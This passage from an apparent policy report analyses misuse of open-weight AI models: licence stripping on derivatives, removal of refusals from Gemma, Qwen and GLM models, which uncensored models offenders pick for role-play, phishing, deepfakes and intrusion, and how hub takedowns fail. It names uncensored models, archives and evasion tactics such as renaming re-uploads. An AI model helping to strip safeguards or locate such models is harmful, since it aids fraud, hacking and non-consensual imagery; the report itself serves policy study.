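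When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. Google's terms don't allow this, because anyone who shares a derivative has to pass on the use restrictions and a copy of the agreement. The 15% also includes derivatives of permissively licensed models, whose makers had little reason to change the licence, so the rate for models with use bans could be higher.

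Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure among developers towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain some of the changes, as a modifier may just pick a familiar licence from the list when uploading his work.

People drop a model's licence terms much more often when they build the model into an application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from training datasets through models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub. Some of the models had licences written specifically for AI models, such as Llama's, which often ban particular uses. Of the steps from a model with such a licence to an application, only 4.2% kept that kind of licence, and 77.9% ended in a permissive one. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a model for writing code, 314 had dropped the model's terms.

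The same group's 2025 audit, which used a different sample, found that 0.4% of these steps kept the AI licence. In both samples, very few applications kept the licence terms.

These figures probably overstate how many developers break the rules. An application's licence may cover only its own code, so a program that downloads Llama when it runs can have an MIT licence without implying that Llama has one too. But Jewitt and colleagues found that AI licences commonly require applications to include the original terms even when the rest of the code has a different licence. The 2026 study also covers only popular models whose makers declared their training data, and just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare it.

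Google's terms apply to Gemma wherever someone obtained it, even if the licence label has been removed. But Jewitt and colleagues warn rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". A developer who finds an uncensored Gemma labelled Apache 2.0 has no obvious reason to think that Google restricts its use.

### Who does comply

Under the rule in the opening section, a licence affects a person's choice through legal risk. A fraudster already risks prosecution, so breaking a licence anonymously adds almost no legal risk. A university researcher or an established company has a reputation to protect, and could lose far more by breaking a licence than the model is worth to them. This difference matters because many people who supply uncensored models are not criminals.

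Young removed the refusals from two Google models, Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B. He published his versions of Gemma-4-31B, the newer model, with some use restrictions of his own, but withheld all five of his versions of Gemma-2-27B because Google's policy might forbid him to share them. The comparison is unusually direct because the same researcher altered models from the same developer and decided what to publish based on the licence.

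It made little difference to anyone looking for an uncensored Gemma 2, because other people had already published some. Young accepts that a licence is not a technical control. One researcher who respects the licence can't remove a model from circulation, and modifiers who upload under pseudonyms have less to fear from Google than he does.

*Residual Paving* is also cautious, though less so. The researchers checked Gemma's terms before deciding what to release. They recommend that any published version of their altered model keep refusing harmful requests by default and carry Google's use restrictions.

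Google's change of licence may eventually show how many modifiers think this way. If the old terms deterred many of them, Gemma 4 should have more uncensored derivatives relative to its popularity than Gemma 3 had. The comparison would have to account for refusal removal becoming automated in late 2025.

Hosting companies can also act on a licence and, unlike developers, can delete the copy that everyone is downloading. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a model that someone had fine-tuned to sing as Xi Jinping, China's leader. Staff cited a clause in the licence of one of the model's components, on the grounds that the model was clearly for political use. Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had asked for the removal.

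The case did not involve crime, but a host could use a licence's ban on removing safeguards in the same way. The host would need to know that the ban applied, which is harder when an uploader has relabelled the model. Apache 2.0 and MIT contain no such ban, so for models under those licences the host would have to rely on its own content rules.

Businesses that can be identified do not always comply with licences. The 25 web applications that Lin and colleagues counted had public websites, and many charged their customers, yet they used models whose licences forbade that use. Their operators may not have read the terms, or may have thought that the hobbyists who made many of these models were unlikely to sue. A licence from Google or Meta might worry them more, but mainly if they expected the company to find out and act.

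## Capability, size and ease of use

People may choose a model because it can do the job and they can run it, whatever its developer did about safety. The evidence mostly supports this for undemanding work such as role-play, because old and fairly small models that are easy to install remain common. Breaking into computer systems takes a much stronger model. The strongest open models often attempt break-ins even when nobody has removed their refusals, so counts of uncensored derivatives can miss this kind of misuse.

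### What application builders install

10a Labs provides the broadest evidence on applications. It found 1,643 GitHub applications that use uncensored models, and 499 (30%) of them use models from the Dolphin series. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to convenience, because Ollama's registry offers Dolphin by default and a builder can install it with one command. The descriptions of 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

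Dolphin's creator has altered models from several developers, including Mistral and Meta. Someone who installs Dolphin because it is convenient may not know or care whose safeguards the creator removed.

Convenience is a plausible explanation, but Ollama may also list Dolphin because it was already popular. 10a Labs found many of the applications by searching for model names, which makes projects that use a well-known series easier to find. The timing does fit the convenience explanation, because the growth in applications described earlier began as Ollama matured.

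Convenience explains less about the projects that attract the most attention. The leading producer of Chinese-based derivatives supplies only 109 of the 1,643 applications, but these have 4,264 of the total of about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. The 109 average 39 stars each, compared with 7 across all the applications. A few very popular projects could account for much of the difference.

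10a Labs doesn't say which models are used in the quarter of applications it classed as explicitly malicious, so we can't tell whether their builders chose different models from other builders. It describes one GitHub user who maintains two offensive hacking tools, both built on a Dolphin version of Mixtral from 2023. The user adapted the model to hacking with written instructions and connected tools, without altering it further.

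### What fits on a home computer

Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the uncensored repositories that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face. This figure counts uploads and doesn't directly measure which models applications use, but it suggests that the people who modify and repackage models intend them to run on home computers.

The main limit is memory. A rough estimate of how much a model needs is:

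memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Compressed models often use about 4 bits per weight. The table applies the formula at 4 bits and leaves out the extra memory that a long conversation takes.

| Model | Parameters | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the most common size range | 8 billion | 4 GB |
| MythoMax, a role-play model | 13 billion | 6.5 GB |
| lzlv, another uncensored model | 70 billion | 35 GB |
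| Kimi K3, a leading open model | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |

The figure for Kimi K3's size comes from the investor Tunguz. An ordinary laptop can run the models in the first two rows. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) ran compressed models of up to 14 billion parameters on a laptop with 32 GB of memory and no dedicated graphics chip. In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) used four data-centre chips to run GLM-5.3-Flash and eight to run a DeepSeek model, although fewer might have been enough.

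*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip catch up with the best AI performance within a year. Someone who only uses models that run at home is therefore roughly a year behind, which matters a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

### Why a model from 2023 was still in use

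People do not simply choose the strongest model they can run. MythoMax was the most common uncensored backend among the 52 web applications that Lin and colleagues examined, although people could run stronger models by 2025.

The most likely reason is that these applications mostly didn't need a better model. Of the 52, 37 offered NSFW role-play, which depends more on a model's writing style and how rarely it refuses requests than on its reasoning. MythoMax was made for role-play, and a newer model that scores higher on mathematics may write worse erotica. Replacing a model also takes work and could annoy customers who like its characters as they are.

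Size alone does not explain the choice either. The runner-up, lzlv, is more than five times as large as MythoMax, but a service can spread the cost of running it over its subscribers.

The count only shows which models the applications offered. Most offered several, so many could have kept MythoMax available while their customers mostly used something else. Some customers wanted more capability, and the role-play service Muah.AI charged them up to $99.99 a month for it.

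Even a tiny model is enough for some abuse. The Hitler chatbot from the opening section runs on a model with 410 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. Lin and colleagues sent it 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred. It responded to nearly all of them, and its answers averaged about 4 on their five-point scale of harm.

Phishing text probably doesn't require a very capable model. The first WormGPT, which customers bought partly for scam emails, apparently ran on GPT-J, a small and dated model. Its sales don't prove that the emails worked.

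### Compliance is not competence

A model that agrees to help with a harder task may still do it badly. Carleo and colleagues tested compliance and ability separately in three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models for writing code. They asked each model to rewrite 70 safe programs to include a common database flaw, three times in its original form and three times after they had removed its refusals. Software checked the results for the flaw, and two of the researchers reviewed everything it flagged.

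The programs came from two collections, and the table gives the results for both as a range.

| Model size | Refused before removal | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0–7% | 32–50% | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5–73% | 22–94% | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 0% | 88–97% |

Removing refusals did not help the smallest model, which had rarely refused. It often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part. With refusals removed, the largest model went from refusing everything to succeeding nearly every time. Someone who chose not to modify it because it was the strictest would have missed a model at least as good as the others.

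Strict refusals therefore won't necessarily push someone who modifies models towards a weaker one, as long as the refusals are easy to remove. But the experiment covers only one model family and one well-known flaw. The task also can't have been very demanding, because the 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as the one twice its size.

Young cites *Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026), which found that removing refusals raised compliance far more than skill. David and Gervais tested three small Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

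Reducing refusals could do little to raise the models' average score on legitimate security tasks, because the original models had refused only 17% of those tasks and most of their failures came from a lack of ability. The compliance figures are rough because they come from only 30 unsafe requests, ten to each of three models. The models complied with about 3 of the 30 before the change and 14 after it.

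Training the models on 240 examples of similar security tasks helped far more, raising the score from 0.46 to 0.87, while the models complied with only 13% of unsafe requests. Someone who wants a competent hacking assistant might gain more from training a model on the task than from removing its refusals. But the 0.87 may overstate the trained models' ability, because David and Gervais scored answers by fixed rules, and training can teach a model to give the kind of answer that scores well under those rules. When they ran the repaired code for four of the tasks, the original model passed one and the trained model passed two.

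### Intrusion needs a stronger model

To break into a network, a model has to work as an agent, trying one step after another and recovering from its mistakes. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four models with their uncensored versions on 30 security tasks in a closed test environment, running each version five times on every task.

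The uncensored version of Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 21 of 150 attempts, compared with one for the original. But David and Gervais recorded no refusals in the runs with this model, and they found a similar gap on ordinary programming tasks, so something other than refusal must explain at least part of the difference. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the original did better, with eight successes to the uncensored version's three. An altered Llama model could not use the test's tools properly. None of the models solved the hardest tasks, which involved proving that a flaw could be triggered or that a repair had worked.

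Zabihi and Pelaseyed, who work for a security company, tested newer and more capable models on exploiting flaws in web applications and reproducing known flaws in other software.

| Model | Tasks | Solved by the original | Solved by the uncensored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78 on web applications | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 120 on other software | 17 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78 on web applications | 23 | 23 |
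| GLM-5.3-Flash | 120 on other software | 22 | 36 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and it would not be if the result on a single task changed. It also reversed when outside companies hosted the models under a different test set-up, with the original solving 69 of the same 120 tasks and the uncensored version 56. Zabihi and Pelaseyed found no refusals in excerpts from the original models' runs, but they may have missed some because the excerpts left out much of the text.

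In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two leading open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by trying again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

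GLM-5.3 refused most requests in Anthropic's test, but those requests were clearly harmful. The tasks an attacker gives an agent can look like ordinary security work, especially when split into small steps. If unaltered models will do these tasks, an attacker has little reason to look for an uncensored derivative, which might be less reliable.

These results suggest that offenders with different aims will choose differently.

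| Task | Capability needed | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Erotic role-play or hateful text | Little | A familiar uncensored derivative, often an old one |
| Phishing text | Little | Whatever is easiest to install or reach |
| Simple malicious code | Moderate | A mid-sized coding model, altered if it refuses |
| Intrusion into a network | High | The strongest model that will attempt the work, altered or not |

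The last two rows are predictions from tests of ability. No study has followed a sample of intruders and recorded which models they considered.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether that strongest model is open or closed depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. AISI then tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

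The gap in hacking ability may have stopped shrinking. By October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened again over the summer. The lag in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI estimated it at about three months in October 2025, and has found an average of four months since January 2026.

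Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to published test questions, but an offender's target won't resemble them.

Whether a model can do the job matters more to a criminal, though, than how many months it trails closed models. In another Epoch AI study, from October 2026, the open model GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000. A better closed model would be little extra use to someone who only wanted one of those attacks.

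### When an open model becomes the better buy

Most of the criminal services that investigators have traced resold closed models. This makes sense while closed models are clearly stronger, but the company that runs the model can close the seller's accounts, and a jailbreak that works today may fail next month.

The rule from the opening section shows when a seller would switch from a closed model to an open one. In an invented example, a closed model is worth $100 to him for intrusion work and costs him $30 in fees, replacement accounts and effort, while an open model is worth $60 and costs $10. The closed model comes out ahead, $70 to $50. If a new open model is worth $85 at the same $10 cost, its net value is $75 and he should switch, even though the closed model is still stronger. He switches once the difference in usefulness falls below the $20 difference in cost. For phishing, where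 either model might be worth $35, the open one is already the better choice.

Criminals could switch to open models sooner because jailbreaks can make closed models less accurate. Young cites research in which jailbreaks cut models' accuracy by as much as 92%, whereas in his own experiments, removing refusals from the weights did little harm to ability. A jailbroken closed model may therefore be weaker in practice than its benchmark scores suggest. However, the 92% is a worst case, and sellers presumably keep the jailbreaks that reduce accuracy least.

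Open models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those are the developers' own prices for hosted access, so a seller who paid them would still depend on a company that could cut him off. Running the model privately avoids that but means renting data-centre chips. An offender who uses a stolen account on a closed service would save nothing by switching to an open model, because someone else pays the bill.

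It is unclear whether sellers have begun to switch to open models. Of the two most recent services described earlier, Kriminal relied mainly on a closed model and Luciferus appeared to run an open one. Stronger evidence of a switch would be an established service that dropped a closed model soon after a strong open release, without having lost its accounts. Investigators might be slow to notice, because privately run models are harder to trace.

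## Whether offenders move to another model

When a developer makes its model harder to misuse, some offenders switch to another model and others give up. Studies of physical crime usually find less switching than people expect. But switching models is easier than finding another car to steal, because copying a model costs almost nothing. Users have also restored thousands of the models that hubs deleted. One developer's precautions probably do little to prevent offences that an old model can handle. They can do more to prevent offences that need a strong model, but only if the developers of other strong models take precautions too.

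### Four premises

The argument that one developer's care is useless runs as follows:

1. Models without working safeguards are already public, or a rival will soon release one.
2. Nobody can recall them.
3. At least one of them is good enough for the offence.
4. Offenders can find it and switch to it at little cost.

If all four are true, hardening one more model costs the developer something and costs offenders nothing.

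The first premise is plainly true, since developers have published many pretrained checkpoints and modifiers have published thousands of uncensored derivatives. The second premise is nearly always true. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than 6 million downloads in the month before it disappeared from Hugging Face, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Civitai kept hosting it and hundreds of its derivatives. Even if Civitai had deleted it too, everyone who had downloaded it would still have had it.

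The third and fourth premises depend on the offence and the offender.

### The reply from friction

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They mainly dispute the fourth premise, arguing that extra effort deters some people even if it doesn't stop determined offenders, and that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill.

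Their main evidence is research on online piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though anyone willing to look could still find the pirated copies. This shows that small obstacles change what casual users do. However, the links were removed from the search engines that most people use, so the change resembles action by a large hub more than one developer's choice about training. People who gave up on piracy could also buy a legal copy, whereas someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate has no legal alternative.

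Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early releases shape what comes later. LAION-5B, the image collection behind Stable Diffusion 1.x, came out in March 2022, and its makers did not publish a version cleaned of abuse material until August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use some of them. This is a good reason to take care with the first strong model of a new kind, such as a video generator. It is less useful to a developer whose rivals have already released one, because any mistakes in those earlier releases could also have lasting effects.

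### An example with two developers

In this invented example, developers A and B each release a strong open model, and an old model without safeguards is also available. For an offender who uses any of the three, running costs and legal risk together amount to $20. The table gives the value of each model's help for two kinds of crime.

| Model | Worth to an intruder | Worth to a phisher |
|---|---|---|
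| A | $100 | $40 |
| B | $90 | $39 |
| Old model | $10 | $37 |

Suppose that hardening a model reduces its worth to $15 for either crime, and that no modifier can undo this. This assumption is generous, since tamper-resistant training is unproven and ordinary refusal training is easy to remove. Each offender picks the option worth the most after subtracting the $20, or uses no AI if every option would lose money.

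| Who hardens | Intruder's choice | Intruder's gain | Phisher's choice | Phisher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A | $80 | A | $20 |
| Only A | B | $70 | B | $19 |
| Only B | A | $80 | A | $20 |
| Both | No AI | $0 | Old model | $17 |

The intruder loses $10 if only A hardens its model, nothing if only B does, and all $80 if both do. Each developer could see almost no benefit from its own safeguard and drop it, although the two together would stop the intruder from using AI. The phisher loses only $3 even when both developers harden their models, because the old model is nearly as good for phishing.

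The result for intruders is fragile. If a third developer releases an unguarded model worth $85, the intruder's gain goes back up to $65.

The example also assumes that every offender knows about every model. Suppose instead that 1,000 intruders use A and 300 of them would not look for another model. Hardening A stops those 300, while the other 700 move to B. B's over-representation ratio would rise, and someone who looked only at B would think misuse was getting worse.

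### Steering locks in Britain and Germany

Car makers ran something close to this experiment when they introduced steering column locks. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) compared countries that introduced the locks in different ways.

Britain's manufacturers agreed to fit steering locks to new cars from 1970 and 1971, and older cars stayed as they were. Between 1969 and 1973, new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen vehicles to 5.1%. But the risk to older cars nearly doubled, and total thefts rose by 42%. West Germany required locks on new cars and most motorcycles from July 1961, and vehicles already on the road had to have them by the end of June 1962. Thefts of motor vehicles in 1963 were 20% lower than in 1960.

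Britain's result looks like the row in which only A hardens, and Germany's looks like the row in which both do. But the countries also differed in other ways, and their policies were ten years apart. Car theft was rising in Britain anyway, so the locks didn't cause all of the 42%.

Britain's approach can still work if it lasts long enough. The European Union later required electronic immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without its key, on new cars only. *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) estimated that the device cut car theft by 40%, even after counting the thefts that moved to unprotected cars. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016) examined seven countries and found that thefts fell by 34 to 46% in the five years after half of each country's vehicles had immobilisers. Before that point the results varied. In Australia thefts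 kept rising until 2001, probably because thieves could still find plenty of unprotected cars. Some of the most committed thieves also turned to worse crimes, such as burgling houses for car keys.

### How often crime moves

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. They concluded that displacement is the exception and that, when it happens, it is usually smaller than the project's benefit. According to *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the evaluations looked for displacement 572 times and found it 26% of the time. They found that crime also fell outside the project 27% of the time.

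These percentages show how often evaluators detected any displacement, so 26% is not the share of offenders who moved. The rate varied by type of displacement, from 36% for moving to another time to 22% for changing tactics, with choosing another target at 33%. Switching models most resembles changing tactics, but the 22% figure is based on only 49 checks.

Earlier reviews had similar findings. The guide reports that in 1993 Eck found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies, and that in 1994 Hesseling found none in 40% of 55 studies. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of measures covering larger areas, also concluded that displacement is not common. All of these reviews could have missed offenders who moved somewhere the researchers had no data, and the guide gives internet fraud as an example of a crime that is hard to detect.

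According to the guide, career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for another opportunity when one is blocked, while opportunists are more likely to stop. Offenders also prefer places and methods they already know. If this holds for AI, a fraudster who loses one model will find another, but a curious teenager may not. This supports the reply from friction only for opportunists like the teenager.

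### Where the comparison fails

Several things that limit displacement in physical crime are weak or absent with AI models.

Protecting half of all cars left thieves with half as many easy targets, and once one thief took a car, the next had to find another. If developers protected half of all open models, every offender could still get a free copy of the best unprotected one, because any number of people can copy the same model.

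Old cars also wear out, unlike old AI models. By 2013, according to Morgan and colleagues, fewer than 3% of vehicles on British roads dated from before 1997, so nearly all had immobilisers.

Any offender can also use a model that someone else has modified. Distance matters less than it does for theft, because a thief may not know the next town, while another model on the same hub is a few clicks away.

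Habit discourages switching between AI models too. Some role-play services kept using the same derivatives for two years, although better ones were available. But habit can also keep offenders on unguarded models. Displacement between AI models is probably more common than the 22 to 33% reported in the crime reviews. Nobody has measured it directly, and the best indirect evidence comes from cases in which a hub deleted models.

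### Civitai bans real people

In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. It cited new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the makers of non-consensual pornography "at least temporarily". *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that 33,804 of the 221,304 items it surveyed on Civitai (15%) copied real people.

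Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it deleted the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. By July they had put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They gave the copies dull names such as "Test model" so that searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. A separate website matched each deleted model to its new location.

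404 Media puts the number of deleted models at 50,000 or more, so users had visibly restored about a tenth of them within two months. With Wagner and Cetinic's lower count, the share would be about 15%. Both figures are minimums, because the reporter could find only copies listed on that website, and many people had private copies. But someone who wanted a model of a minor celebrity, or who didn't know about the website, may have found nothing.

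Wagner and Cetinic also point out that the ban can't affect copies people already have. It could still stop new models from reaching users on Civitai. That may matter more for people who aren't famous, because someone who wants to target a neighbour has to make a new model, while hundreds already exist for a celebrity.

No study seems to have measured how many deepfakes people made before and after the ban. The nearest evidence is about sites where people share the finished images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three forums from November 2024 to September 2025. In late April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images, and a week later the best-known deepfake site, MrDeepfakes, shut down. The study used activity in other kinds of pornography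 on the same forums to estimate what deepfake activity would have been without these events. Actual activity matched or exceeded the estimate on all three forums, and the increases lasted.

Civitai's ban came in the middle of that period, so it evidently didn't cause a collapse either. But deepfake tools were improving at the time, and a comparison with ordinary pornography can't show how much of the increase came from MrDeepfakes users and how much from a general rise in deepfakes. On one forum the increase had begun before the vote. The researchers also found no sign that the forums were removing posts, so the study tests the threat of enforcement more than enforcement itself.

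### What a takedown leaves behind

The rescue of Civitai's models was part of a wider pattern. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models, counting copies on different hubs separately. The models were advertised for uses that the main hubs prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content and copyright infringement. Hubs had mirrored 41% of the models across sites. About 12% were still available through an archive site after the original hub banned them. The archive publishes no content rules, and many models moved there on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened an earlier policy.

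Users of the anonymous forum 4chan rely on an archive even more. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined 1,451 sexual models that people shared there for making fake nudes. One archive supplied 98.7% of them, and 63% of the models on it had disappeared from their original hub at least once. The study looked only at links that still worked, which left out any model that had vanished for good, so the 63% doesn't show what share of deleted models survive.

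Language models last for a similar reason. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original uncensored model on Hugging Face, so deleting the original usually leaves copies available. Originals from the leading producer of Chinese-based derivatives have more than nine copies each, while the rest average about two.

One account had published 936 of these copies, 11% of the total, but the account and its models have since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them. It says copies of the models remain elsewhere, but doesn't report how many of the 936 it could still find. The claim is plausible because other repackagers often compress the same originals and anyone could have saved the files.

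All the copies in that count were on Hugging Face, though, so they protect a model against the loss of one account but not against Hugging Face deleting every version. The company could trace many of them through the tags that declare a parent model. A few accounts do most of the repackaging, so 10a Labs considers it the narrowest bottleneck in the chain. Acting against those accounts would probably be more disruptive than pursuing a thousand modifiers, but much of the work is automated, and someone else could take it over.

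### How Hugging Face applies its rules

Hugging Face has not tried anything so broad. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags showing that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker's article of 11 November for the AI news site Transformer. The hacking rule in its content policy is based on what a model was designed for, so whether a model breaks the rule depends largely on how the uploader describes it.

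In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 with a name indicating that it was for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offers another altered GLM-5.3 without those words in its name, and says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users must accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader's version stayed up even though it is described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and its makers claim to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one and left the others.

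Enforcement against sexual deepfakes has also been partial. The policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but in 2025 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly banned models of real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models re-uploaded from Civitai stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of the users it had identified in an earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone.

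These cases are therefore a poor test of what a determined hub could achieve. They show that offenders can get round rules that depend on a model's name or on complaints from journalists. A hub could catch at least the exact copies by comparing the files themselves with a list of banned ones. Civitai already gives each file a digital fingerprint, which the archivists use to find the copies on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could use the same fingerprints to remove them.

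### Old models stay but fall behind

A safeguard can only keep offenders from doing things that the best unguarded model can't do. Suppose, on an invented scale of difficulty, that the best unguarded model can handle tasks up to 60 and a new hardened model can handle tasks up to 75. The safeguard keeps offenders from the tasks between 60 and 75, but it makes no difference below 60, however well it works. If a rival releases an unguarded model four months later that can handle tasks up to 75, the safeguard will have delayed offenders' access to those tasks by four months.

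The limit of 60 can only rise, because old models stay available. Hardening a model therefore protects almost nothing if an unguarded rival is stronger, and it protects the most if the model is the strongest open one. So GLM-5.3 matters more than the thousands of small uncensored models on Hugging Face. In a test by Anthropic that Stokel-Walker describes, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. People who have it will keep that ability even if later models are hardened.

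How much a delay helps depends on the crime. Software companies can use four months to find and fix flaws, so an attack that would have worked in March may fail in July. A person's face doesn't change in that time, so with faked images, a delay protects only people who would have been targeted during it.

The table applies the third and fourth premises to five kinds of misuse. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

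| Misuse | Is an unguarded model good enough? | Can offenders switch easily? | Likely effect of one developer's working safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic role-play and hateful text | Yes, even one from 2023 | Yes, and services often choose for them | Almost none |
| Phishing | Yes | Yes, including to closed models | Almost none |
| Sexual images of real people | Yes, though newer models look more realistic | Committed users can, but some casual ones may not | Fewer casual offenders |
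| Realistic sexual video | Yes, since the release of Wan 2.x | Less easily, because video needs better hardware | Small, unless the new model is clearly better |
| Breaking into networks | For some tasks, since the release of GLM-5.3 | Yes, for skilled offenders who can rent the hardware | A delay for tasks that GLM-5.3 can't do |

The argument that one developer's care is useless is close to correct for the first two. It is weakest for intrusion, where a stronger model still makes a large difference. Even there, hardening new open models would not stop every intruder, because some may be able to buy stolen access to a closed one.
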